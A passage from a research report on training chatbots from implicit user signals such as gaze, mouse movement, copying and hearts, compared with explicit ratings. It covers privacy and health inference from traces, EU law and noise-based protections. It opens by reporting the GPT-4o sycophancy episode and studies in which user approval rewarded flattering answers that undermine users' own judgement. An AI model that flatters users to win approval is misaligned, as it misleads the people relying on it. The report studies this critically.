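If these accounts are right, return visits failed as a safeguard, even though they are better evidence than session length in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Some OpenAI testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went by users' reactions. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

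Later evidence from real conversations also suggests that approval can reward the wrong behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to undermine people's control over their own beliefs and decisions received thumbs-up ratings more often than rated conversations overall. However, the ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

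*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared models at successive stages of training and concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If so, removing user feedback from training would probably leave some sycophancy behind. The finding weakens the case for blaming preference data whenever a chatbot flatters its users, but it doesn't settle what happened to GPT-4o, because a new reward can still make an existing tendency worse.

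### Measuring satisfaction later

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, similarly contends that short-term evaluations favour answers that affirm what the user believes, and that models then fail to separate emotional support from agreement.

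Waiting for the consequences of an answer can improve the feedback. *RLHS* (2025) used DPO to train two versions of Llama 3 8B, one on immediate feedback and the other on feedback that took account of simulated consequences. Each person used one version before deciding whether to buy a product, rated the model straight away, and rated it again after learning how the decision had turned out. The version trained on immediate feedback got slightly higher ratings at first. The other version's first and second ratings did not differ significantly ($p = 0.90$).

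This is encouraging, although failing to detect a fall doesn't prove there was none. A purchase is also an easy case, because its outcome is clear and follows soon after the advice. Advice about a relationship may take months to show a benefit, and by then many other things will have influenced the result.

Delayed behaviour is also hard to connect to a single answer. Pang and colleagues tried to predict how many more messages or words a user would send, but dropped both signals after their classifiers were right less than 60% of the time. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict than hearts. They found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This correlation may arise because people who already like a chatbot both give hearts and return, so training the model to collect hearts may not bring more people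 back.

What developers measure later also matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people over time and found the effect its title describes. But the emotional well-being of people who used sycophantic AI didn't differ from that of people who used neutral or challenging AI, so a developer who waited weeks and then asked users how they felt would have missed the effect.

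OpenAI also promised users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour. According to the 2026 study, a choice of personality or style would probably not be enough, partly because users can push a chatbot towards validating them.

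## What do these recordings reveal about users, and what limits their collection?

To measure satisfaction weeks after an answer, a developer has to keep records of people's behaviour and link them over time. Records of eye and hand movements collected to compare two answers may also help to identify the reader or suggest an illness, because the way people move depends on their anatomy, age and health.

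Chat text can reveal just as much, but users can more easily see and control what they disclose. Someone who types "I have Parkinson's" knows what they have disclosed and could have left it out. A person with a tremor can't easily keep it out of a mouse trace, and couldn't tell from a list of cursor coordinates what a company could infer.

### Identity, age and gender

Fuhl, Sanamrad and Kasneci (2021), in *The Gaze and Mouse Signal as additional Source for User Fingerprints*, used the same webcam software as IFLLM in an experiment on identifying people from their gaze and mouse movements. They recorded six people browsing a fixed set of websites, 12 times each, for at least five minutes at a time. They divided the screen into a grid of 10 by 10 cells and kept only the share of gaze or mouse positions in each cell. After training on half of the 72 recordings, their program correctly identified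 the person in 80.6% of the remaining recordings using gaze and 69.4% using mouse movement, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing.

Six people are too few to show how well this would work on a site with thousands of visitors. The program may also have learned the tracker's errors, since a person whose gaze the webcam always places too far left is recognisable by that error. The mouse result is more worrying in practice because a page can log cursor movements without asking permission.

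Better equipment makes it much easier to identify people by their gaze. Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024), in *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, used recordings of 9,202 people wearing a virtual-reality headset and tested their system on 2,455 of them. With 20 seconds of data from both eyes, the system had an equal error rate of 0.04%, which is the error rate at the setting where it rejects the right person as often as it accepts a wrong one.

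Much of that accuracy came from the shape of the eyes. The headset estimated both the direction of the pupil and the person's actual line of sight, and the angle between the two differs from person to person. That angle alone gave an error rate of 0.27%, whereas the left eye's line of sight alone gave 8.53%. A webcam tracker that outputs only a point on the screen is closer to the second case. Lohr and colleagues also roughly estimate that their system would do no better than chance at picking one person out of 148,000, so a chatbot with millions of users would need other information, such as location, to narrow the search.

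Short mouse traces also carry some information about age and gender. *My Mouse, My Rules* (Leiva, Arapakis and Iordanou, 2021) analysed one session from each of 1,467 people who were asked to look for a present on a Google results page. The average trace had only 25 cursor positions. A small neural network separated people aged 18 to 35 from those aged 36 to 66 with an AUC of 0.71, and men from women with an AUC of 0.65. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The predictions are too weak to classify an individual reliably, but an advertiser might still find them useful.

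### Health and emotional state

The strongest health results come from tests designed to measure movement. In *Computer mouse use captures ataxia and parkinsonism, enabling accurate measurement and detection* (2019), Gajos, Reinecke and colleagues gave a clicking test lasting a few minutes to 95 people with ataxia (poor coordination), 46 with parkinsonism and 29 healthy people. Their model recognised 91.3% of the people with parkinsonism and flagged none of the healthy group. However, the people with parkinsonism were 66 years old on average, and the healthy group 26. The researchers adjusted for this using data from 229,017 online volunteers, but acknowledge that age may still have inflated the results.

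Data from everyday use is less controlled, but a company can collect it for much longer. *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals* used search terms and cursor movements, including signs of tremor, to predict which people would later type a search suggesting that they had Parkinson's disease. The AUC was 0.94 with 18 months of logs and 0.82 with six. The researchers didn't have medical diagnoses, so they used these later searches as a substitute.

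Even with a high AUC, the model would produce many false alarms. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of people without such a search, it found 42% of the people with one. If these rates held for the disease itself and 50 of 10,000 users had it, the model would correctly flag 21 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. Most of the flagged users would not have the disease, so a company could cause harm by acting on these predictions.

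Gaze may also reveal psychological conditions. *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (2021) describes research in which anxious people watched for threats and depressed people looked at positive images for less time. Inferring such conditions requires knowing what the person was looking at, whereas identifying someone can work from eye movements alone. A chatbot company that records gaze also knows what was on the screen, because its model wrote the text. But ordinary answers may not provoke such differences, since many of these studies used images chosen to do so.

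The evidence on emotional state is much weaker. In *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?* (2021), Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues randomly assigned 994 people to a high-stress or low-stress condition. The high-stress group did hard counting tasks in what they believed was a test of intelligence. They reported more stress, but neither standard statistics nor machine learning found a clear difference in how the two groups used the mouse.

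The field study *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* found that stressed people tended to move the mouse either fast and inaccurately or slowly and accurately. When speed rose by one standard deviation and accuracy fell by one, or the reverse, the odds of stress were 1.53 times as high. This would raise a 20% chance of feeling stressed to about 28%. An effect of this size could be useful for studying a large group of workers, but it is weak evidence about whether one person is stressed at a given moment.

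### When traces count as personal or biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A mouse trace stored with an account is therefore personal data, even if it reveals nothing about health. Replacing the account name with a code doesn't change this as long as someone could reasonably link the trace back to the person. Chang and colleagues anonymised the workers' IDs before releasing IFLLM, but the experiment by Fuhl and colleagues suggests that the traces themselves might sometimes identify the workers.

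Biometric data is a narrower category, which Article 4 defines as personal data produced by technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. Gaze and mouse movement can both qualify, depending on how a company processes them. The stricter rules in Article 9 apply when a company processes biometric data to identify someone uniquely. A company that uses gaze only to predict preferences may therefore fall outside those rules, even if its recordings could identify people.

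Article 9 also protects data about health. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information can belong to a protected category even if it reveals the sensitive fact only indirectly. A company that calculates a tremor score from mouse movement is clearly handling health data. It is harder to say whether the same applies to a company that stores the raw trace and never looks for a tremor.

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Silence or a pre-ticked box isn't enough. For data covered by Article 9, a company that relies on consent must get explicit consent. For other personal data, a company can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, which is how training with an opt-out can be lawful. The ePrivacy Directive also requires consent for reading information from a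 user's device unless the service strictly needs that information, and this requirement arguably covers a script that logs cursor movements for training.

### What the AI Act says about emotions

The EU AI Act's definition of biometric data doesn't require that the data can identify anyone. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from such data, and its recitals list satisfaction among the emotions. A system that infers from gaze whether a user is satisfied therefore plausibly counts as an emotion recognition system. It is less clear whether a system that only predicts which of two answers the user will choose also counts.

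The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices treat emotion inference as based on biometric data when it uses the way someone types, but not when it uses what they write. A classifier that detects dissatisfaction from the words "that's wrong" would therefore fall outside the rules on emotion recognition. By the same reasoning, one that detects it from jerky mouse movements would probably be covered.

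Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This could affect a coding assistant that inferred programmers' frustration from their gaze. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is allowed but counts as high-risk. The duty to tell people that such a system is operating has applied since 2 August 2026. The main duties for these high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, following an amendment (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

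### What providers say about training

Providers' terms tend to describe users' conversations in more detail than their behaviour. According to OpenAI's 2025 help pages, the company could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless users opted out, and it didn't train on business customers' data by default. If someone who had opted out gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI could still train on the whole conversation. Its privacy policy listed "the actions you take" among the data OpenAI collected and allowed the company to use personal data to improve its services, but didn't specify whether an action such as copying an answer could become a training label.

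Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on personal users' chats by default. It then changed its consumer terms and asked these users to choose whether to allow training, with the switch already set to allow it. The change covered chats and coding sessions on the Free, Pro and Max plans but did not apply to commercial customers. The announcement didn't mention copying, cursor movement or gaze.

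Companies that make coding tools have been more specific. GitHub's opt-out policy for individual Copilot plans lists accepted and modified suggestions. Cursor's 2025 data-use page said the company could train on editor actions, prompts and code when a user's Privacy Mode was off. These companies may be more specific because acceptances and edits are already valuable to them.

### Storing less

IFLLM shows that a developer can collect gaze data without storing video, the most sensitive recording. WebGazer runs in the browser, so Chang and colleagues could save only positions on the page, with no images of users' faces or rooms. Thirty seconds of reading still produces around 300 gaze positions and 300 mouse positions. Chang and colleagues warn that their research might encourage companies to track users without consent.

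A developer could go further and calculate the summaries on the user's device, such as the time spent on each answer, then delete the positions. IFLLM's forest used only such summaries, so deleting the positions wouldn't reduce its accuracy. Running the forest on the device too, and sending back only the predicted preference, would reveal even less. Recording positions less often would also limit what they reveal. A Parkinson's tremor typically repeats four to six times a second, so two positions a second couldn't show its rhythm but could still give a fair estimate of how long someone stayed on an answer.

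Summaries can still identify people. Fuhl and colleagues did so using grids that contained no images or timing information. *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026) studies how identity can leak from eye cameras that record coded measurements instead of ordinary pictures, when the same known coding is used each time. Restricting access to gaze data can also fail to protect privacy. Some headsets draw in full detail only the part of the scene that the user is looking at, and *EyeSpy* (2026) shows that their rendering performance can reveal where that is.

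### Adding noise

Another approach is to distort the traces before anyone analyses them. Leiva and colleagues inserted false cursor positions a fraction of a pixel away from the real ones, which made their model's predictions of age and gender no better than chance. But when they retrained the model on distorted traces, its AUC recovered to 0.61 for age and 0.63 for gender, almost the original 0.65. A company that knew about the noise could therefore largely overcome it when predicting gender, although Leiva and colleagues call the method a robust countermeasure.

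Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It adds enough randomness that the result hardly depends on whether one person's data are included. A method $M$ satisfies it at level $\epsilon$ if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one entry and any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Including a person's data can make a result at most 1.6 times as likely when $\epsilon = 0.48$, but up to about $7 \times 10^{20}$ times as likely when $\epsilon = 48$, a limit too high to protect anyone in practice.

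Bozkir, Günlü and colleagues (2020), in *Differential privacy for eye tracking with temporal correlations*, tested several methods between these two levels. They used data from 20 people reading comics, newspapers and textbooks in a headset. They wanted to hide each reader's identity while keeping enough information to tell the type of document. The table compares two of the methods, using the most accurate classifier for each task.

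| Method | Document type identified | Person identified |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the whole recording | About 87% | 100% |
| Noise added to changes within short sections | About 60% in the better versions | About 25% to 40% |
| Guessing | 33% | 5% |

The second method hid identity much better but made the data less useful, and identification was still far more accurate than guessing. The first method's results are suspicious because its accuracy at classifying document types hardly changed between the two levels of $\epsilon$, although the stricter one required 100 times as much noise. Bozkir and colleagues had tuned the method separately for each document type, so the classifiers may have recognised the distortion rather than how people read. The perfect identification could have a similar cause, because they trained the classifiers on the first half of each distorted recording and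 tested them on the second half.

On another dataset, with 17 people, the second method reduced identification to about the level of guessing. Predictions of whether people were looking at something private were almost as accurate with the added noise as without it. But accuracy on that yes-or-no question was only about 60% without the noise, so it couldn't fall much further. IFLLM's preference predictions are nearly as weak, and Bozkir and colleagues didn't test preferences, so it is unknown how much such noise would harm a reward model.

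Their approach also assumes that a trusted organisation collects the original data and adds the noise before sharing it. This protects users from outsiders but not from the company running the chatbot. In local differential privacy, each user's device adds the noise before sending anything, so the company never receives the original trace. However, the same guarantee usually requires more noise, which would be a serious drawback for a signal as weak as mouse movement.

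## How do implicit signals compare with explicit preference labels, and what is unmeasured?

Collecting signals as weak as mouse movement and gaze is worth the privacy risk only if they teach a model something that a developer couldn't learn more easily by asking people. Few experiments test this. Most compare a trained model with its untrained version, or one way of using a signal with another.

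### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A developer who trains one policy on what users did and another on which answers they said they preferred can tell which signal is better only if everything else is the same. The same people should supply both signals, because people who volunteer ratings may want different things from people who don't. Both policies should also use the same prompts, answers, base model and loss.

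A comparison can give each policy the same number of labels or the same number of conversations. Matching labels tests how good each label is, while matching conversations tests what the developer would get in practice, where every conversation leaves some implicit signals but few end in a rating.

A comparison of the two signals should use some other outcome, because each policy will probably do better on the signal it was trained on, whether copying or ratings. Whether people finished their task or got a correct answer would be a more neutral test. The test also has to be large. If one policy would win 55% of comparisons, the developer needs about 800 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The human check in IFLLM used 30 questions.

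Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, came closest to meeting these conditions, although they studied film recommendations instead of chatbots.

| Study and signal | Same users | Same answers or items | Same training | Same budget | Outcome is neither signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, actions on films | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Yes | Yes, a survey | More activity, no significant change in satisfaction |
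| Chang and colleagues, gaze and mouse | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, an LLM judge | Larger gain from mouse-based labels |
| Mozannar and colleagues, accepted and copied code | Yes | Yes | No training | No training | Yes, time per task | Ratings and behaviour both undervalued a faster model |
| Tucker and colleagues, improved texts | Simulated | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes, GPT-4's comparisons | Larger gain from improved texts |
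| Han and colleagues, hearts | No | No | No | No | No | More hearts, lower helpfulness scores |

The IFLLM experiment meets fewer of the conditions than it seems to. It used the workers' stated choices to train the forest to interpret the traces, so the forest's labels depended on both signals. Those labels also cost more to collect than the stated choices they were compared with.

Mozannar and colleagues compared acceptance and ratings against a neutral outcome, measured time, and found that both signals undervalued the larger CodeLlama model. If they had only checked acceptance against ratings, both would have looked reliable. They didn't train a model on either signal.

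At Meta, Han and colleagues added predicted hearts to a reward based on annotators' labels, but never trained a policy on hearts in place of those labels. Across ten versions of the chatbot, predicted and actual changes in how often users gave hearts had a correlation of 0.95. This correlation doesn't measure whether hearts identify good answers.

Other experiments either have no explicit labels for comparison or make the comparison on a narrow task. Wang and colleagues simulated the copying for ImplicitRM. The studies of users' replies had mixed results and mostly compared training with and without the user's complaint. Harada and Oseki compared EEG-based labels with human ratings, but only for writing positive film reviews.

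### Clicks against star ratings

Zhao and colleagues ran their experiment on MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations. They randomly assigned 1,508 volunteers to six recommenders, about 250 to each, and followed each person for a month. Two of the recommenders used matrix factorisation, which gives every user and every film a short list of numbers and predicts a reaction from how well the two lists match. One predicted the star rating the user would give, and the other predicted whether the user would take a positive action, such as opening the film's page or adding it to a wishlist.

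A third recommender combined the two predictions. It learned from new visits how much weight to give each to get more positive actions. Negative actions were ratings of 3.5 stars or lower and clicks on "not interested".

| Measure | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 | 14.1 |
| Views of further recommendation pages per user | 41.8 | 72.6 | 48.4 |
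| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Average satisfaction in the survey | 2.89 | 3.03 | 3.00 |

Training on actions doubled the rate of positive actions but multiplied the rate of negative ones by 2.6. People also looked through many more pages, and across the experiment, people who viewed more pages tended to be less satisfied. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the recommenders, but the survey drew only about 60 answers per question for each one, so it could have missed a modest difference.

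The combination kept most of the extra activity with much less browsing, which suggests that the two kinds of feedback can complement each other. A recommender designed to bring users back within a week did no better than the one trained on ratings. Its satisfaction score of 2.62 was the lowest of the six, though not significantly so.

The experiment has two limits as evidence about chatbots. First, the "implicit" signal was partly explicit, because positive actions included ratings of four stars or more, which made up about 47% of the positive actions during the experiment. Second, MovieLens users rate films often. The year of training data held about 2.1 million ratings and 2 million positive actions, so the main argument for implicit signals, that ratings are scarce, didn't apply.

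Zhao and colleagues didn't vary how often the site asked for ratings, so their experiment doesn't show that frequent requests can lower satisfaction, though Chang and colleagues cite it as evidence for this.

### How much is a predicted label worth?

The strongest argument for implicit signals is that many poor labels may be more useful than a few good ones. A rough calculation illustrates when this is true, but it is not an estimate from data.

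Suppose each conversation ends with the user preferring one of two answers, and a program guesses which one from the user's traces. Write the choice as +1 or −1. If the guess is right with probability $p$ and its mistakes are random, its average value is $2p-1$ times the real choice. At the 64% accuracy of IFLLM's best forest, that is 0.28. To recover the real average, the developer has to divide by 0.28, which also magnifies the noise. The weight of a guess, compared with a stated choice, is therefore about

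$$(2 \times 0.64 - 1)^2 \approx 0.08$$

The theory of DPO with noisy labels leads to the same figure. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove that the gap between the trained policy and the best one is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of labels flipped at random, $d$ the number of policy parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. With 36% of the labels flipped, a developer needs about 13 times as many pairs to keep the same limit.

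A hundred conversations would then provide the equivalent of about 8 stated labels. If 1% to 3% of users leave ratings, the same conversations would provide 1 to 3. The advantage depends heavily on accuracy:

| Agreement with the stated choice | Weight of one guess | Equivalent labels per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 25 |
| 64% | 0.08 | 8 |
| 60.7% | 0.05 | 5 |
| 55% | 0.01 | 1 |

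Without the leak in its feature selection, IFLLM's forest scored 60.7%, which would still leave it ahead. At 55% accuracy, the guesses are worth no more than ratings from 1% of users, and they need about 59% accuracy to match ratings from 3% of users.

Correlated mistakes can remove the advantage even at 64%. Suppose the program treats long reading as a sign of approval, but people also read confusing answers for a long time. It will then make the same mistake in many conversations, and collecting more of them won't cancel it out. If the errors in any two conversations have a correlation $\rho$, then $n$ guesses are only as informative as

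$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 100 guesses count as about 17, which are worth 1.3 stated labels. A million guesses count as 20, worth 1.6 labels, whereas ratings from 1% of users would provide 10,000. Ratings can have correlated errors too, so they might be worth far less than their number suggests.

One experiment suggests that extra data from users' complaints can add little. In *DRIFT*, Wang and colleagues trained models first on about 4,000 examples and then on about 11,000. After two rounds, the larger set raised the WildBench score from 51.1 to 51.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 57.6 to 58.3 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Correlated errors may explain why the gains were small, but clean data also bring diminishing returns.

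The calculation also leaves out the explicit preference labels that someone must collect before a program can learn what the traces mean. More labels may be needed whenever the page layout changes.

### How reliable are stated choices?

People often contradict their own stated choices, which this report has so far counted as correct. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them repeated some of their comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. These samples are small, and a change to "about the same" counted as a disagreement.

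Unreliable stated choices can make a program that predicts them look less accurate than it is. Suppose people have a stable preference and each stated choice matches it 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. They would then repeat a choice $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, as in the experiment. A program that agreed with their stated choices 64% of the time would match the stable preference about 73% of the time, because some of its apparent errors would be the users' mistakes. One of the program's guesses would then be worth about 0.6 of a stated choice instead of 0.08.

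That is probably too favorable to IFLLM because it assumes that the program and the user make unrelated mistakes. The traces come from the moments just before the choice, so if a worker skims both answers and picks one carelessly, the traces record the same careless reading. Having the workers choose again a few days later would show which figure is closer to the truth.

People also disagree with one another. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for models trained on these labels, but a model can do better by predicting the majority view. All three experts agreed on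 57.8% of pairs, so a model that always predicted the majority view would match an individual expert about 86% of the time.

Agreement between human labellers varies with the task. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people who compared answers to 300 prompts, above the 60% to 75% it cites for comparison. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts judged emotional support from language models. They agreed more on whether an answer soothed the user (kappa 0.80) than on whether it endorsed what the user thought (kappa 0.40). Endorsement is the quality closest to sycophancy, so sycophancy, one of the behaviours developers most want to avoid, may be hard for people to label.

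Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels don't express a preference at all. In PRISM, a public set of ratings, they found one person who had scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Across the dataset, when the same person rated a near-identical pair, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 35.7%, but that included pairs in which one request was more harmful. Among pairs with the same meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

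Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, and that removing them changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the ratings and doesn't average out. A simpler explanation for part of the 13-point gap is that someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The remaining annotators aren't necessarily more accurate, and the researchers leave open whether removing the others would improve a reward model.

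Using behaviour as the signal avoids one cause of such labels, since nobody asks the user for an opinion. But a program that interprets mouse traces will still produce a preference for someone who doesn't have one, unless it gives those cases low confidence.

Explicit labels are known to favour long answers. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which length was often the most important feature of a reward model, and report that length had much less weight in their forest. But one of the forest's main inputs was the furthest character the worker had read, which their paper describes as an "effective response length". The forest may therefore favour long answers too.

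The people who provide explicit labels may also be unrepresentative. Users who volunteer ratings tend to have extreme opinions, and Han and colleagues argue that trained annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. A developer can reduce both problems by asking a random sample of users for ratings. Implicit signals cover more people but still underrepresent some, such as satisfied users who never reply.

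### What nobody has measured

No public log appears to record both whether real users copied an answer and whether they said they preferred it. A chatbot company could create one by asking a random sample of users which answer they preferred, whether or not they had copied anything. Researchers could then test ImplicitRM on real copies instead of simulated ones.

Gaze and mouse data are scarce for the usual case, in which a chatbot shows one answer. IFLLM and OASST-ETC both include answers shown one at a time, but their readers knew they would have to judge the answers. A better test would record people during ordinary chatbot use, then ask some of them, without warning, to judge the answer they had just read.

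None of this carries over easily to phones or voice. A phone has no cursor, and a spoken answer gives the user nothing to read. Scrolling, interruptions and tone of voice might serve instead, but each would need its own comparison with stated choices. For voice, data from the Alexa Prize chatbots come closest to allowing that comparison, since they include both ratings and conversation length.

It is also unclear whether a program trained on some users' traces works for others, because the test on new people by Papadopoulos and colleagues used images instead of text. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how to run such a test on chatbot answers. Its reward model learned from explicit choices and predicted those of people outside the training data with 72.8% accuracy. Those choices were easier to predict than IFLLM's, because the test kept only the 291 pairs in which someone had called one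 answer much better. The model used scores for the text and the user's stored memories, so a fairly accurate prediction doesn't always require traces.

Limited access to data restricts research on large current models. The policies in IFLLM had at most 4 billion parameters, and the public chat logs mostly contain answers from older models. Liu and colleagues cite the lack of newer logs as one reason for their experimental design. Researchers can collect stated choices for recent models, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did with answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, but that study recorded no gaze or mouse movement. Companies such as Cursor train larger models on their users' reactions without publishing a comparison with explicit labels.

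It is also unclear how much combining several signals would help. If two signals each matched the user's choice 64% of the time and their errors were independent, giving more weight to cases where they agreed would make the pair worth about 0.15 of a stated label, nearly twice as much as one signal alone. If their errors always coincided, the second signal would add nothing. Measuring this requires gaze, copying, edits and replies from the same conversations, and no study here has collected all four.

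The hardest gap to fill is errors and harm that users don't notice. In IFLLM's human check, Chang and colleagues had the judges search the web because small factual errors were hard to spot at first glance. Ordinary users will rarely do that, so they may read a confident mistake to the end, copy it and rate it highly. Liu and colleagues also found users praising answers that broke a chatbot's safety rules. Behaviour and stated preference can fully agree in these cases, so comparing them won't reveal the problem. Detecting it requires people who independently check the facts and assess the harm, and none of the comparisons in the table had such people evaluate policies trained on each kind of signal.
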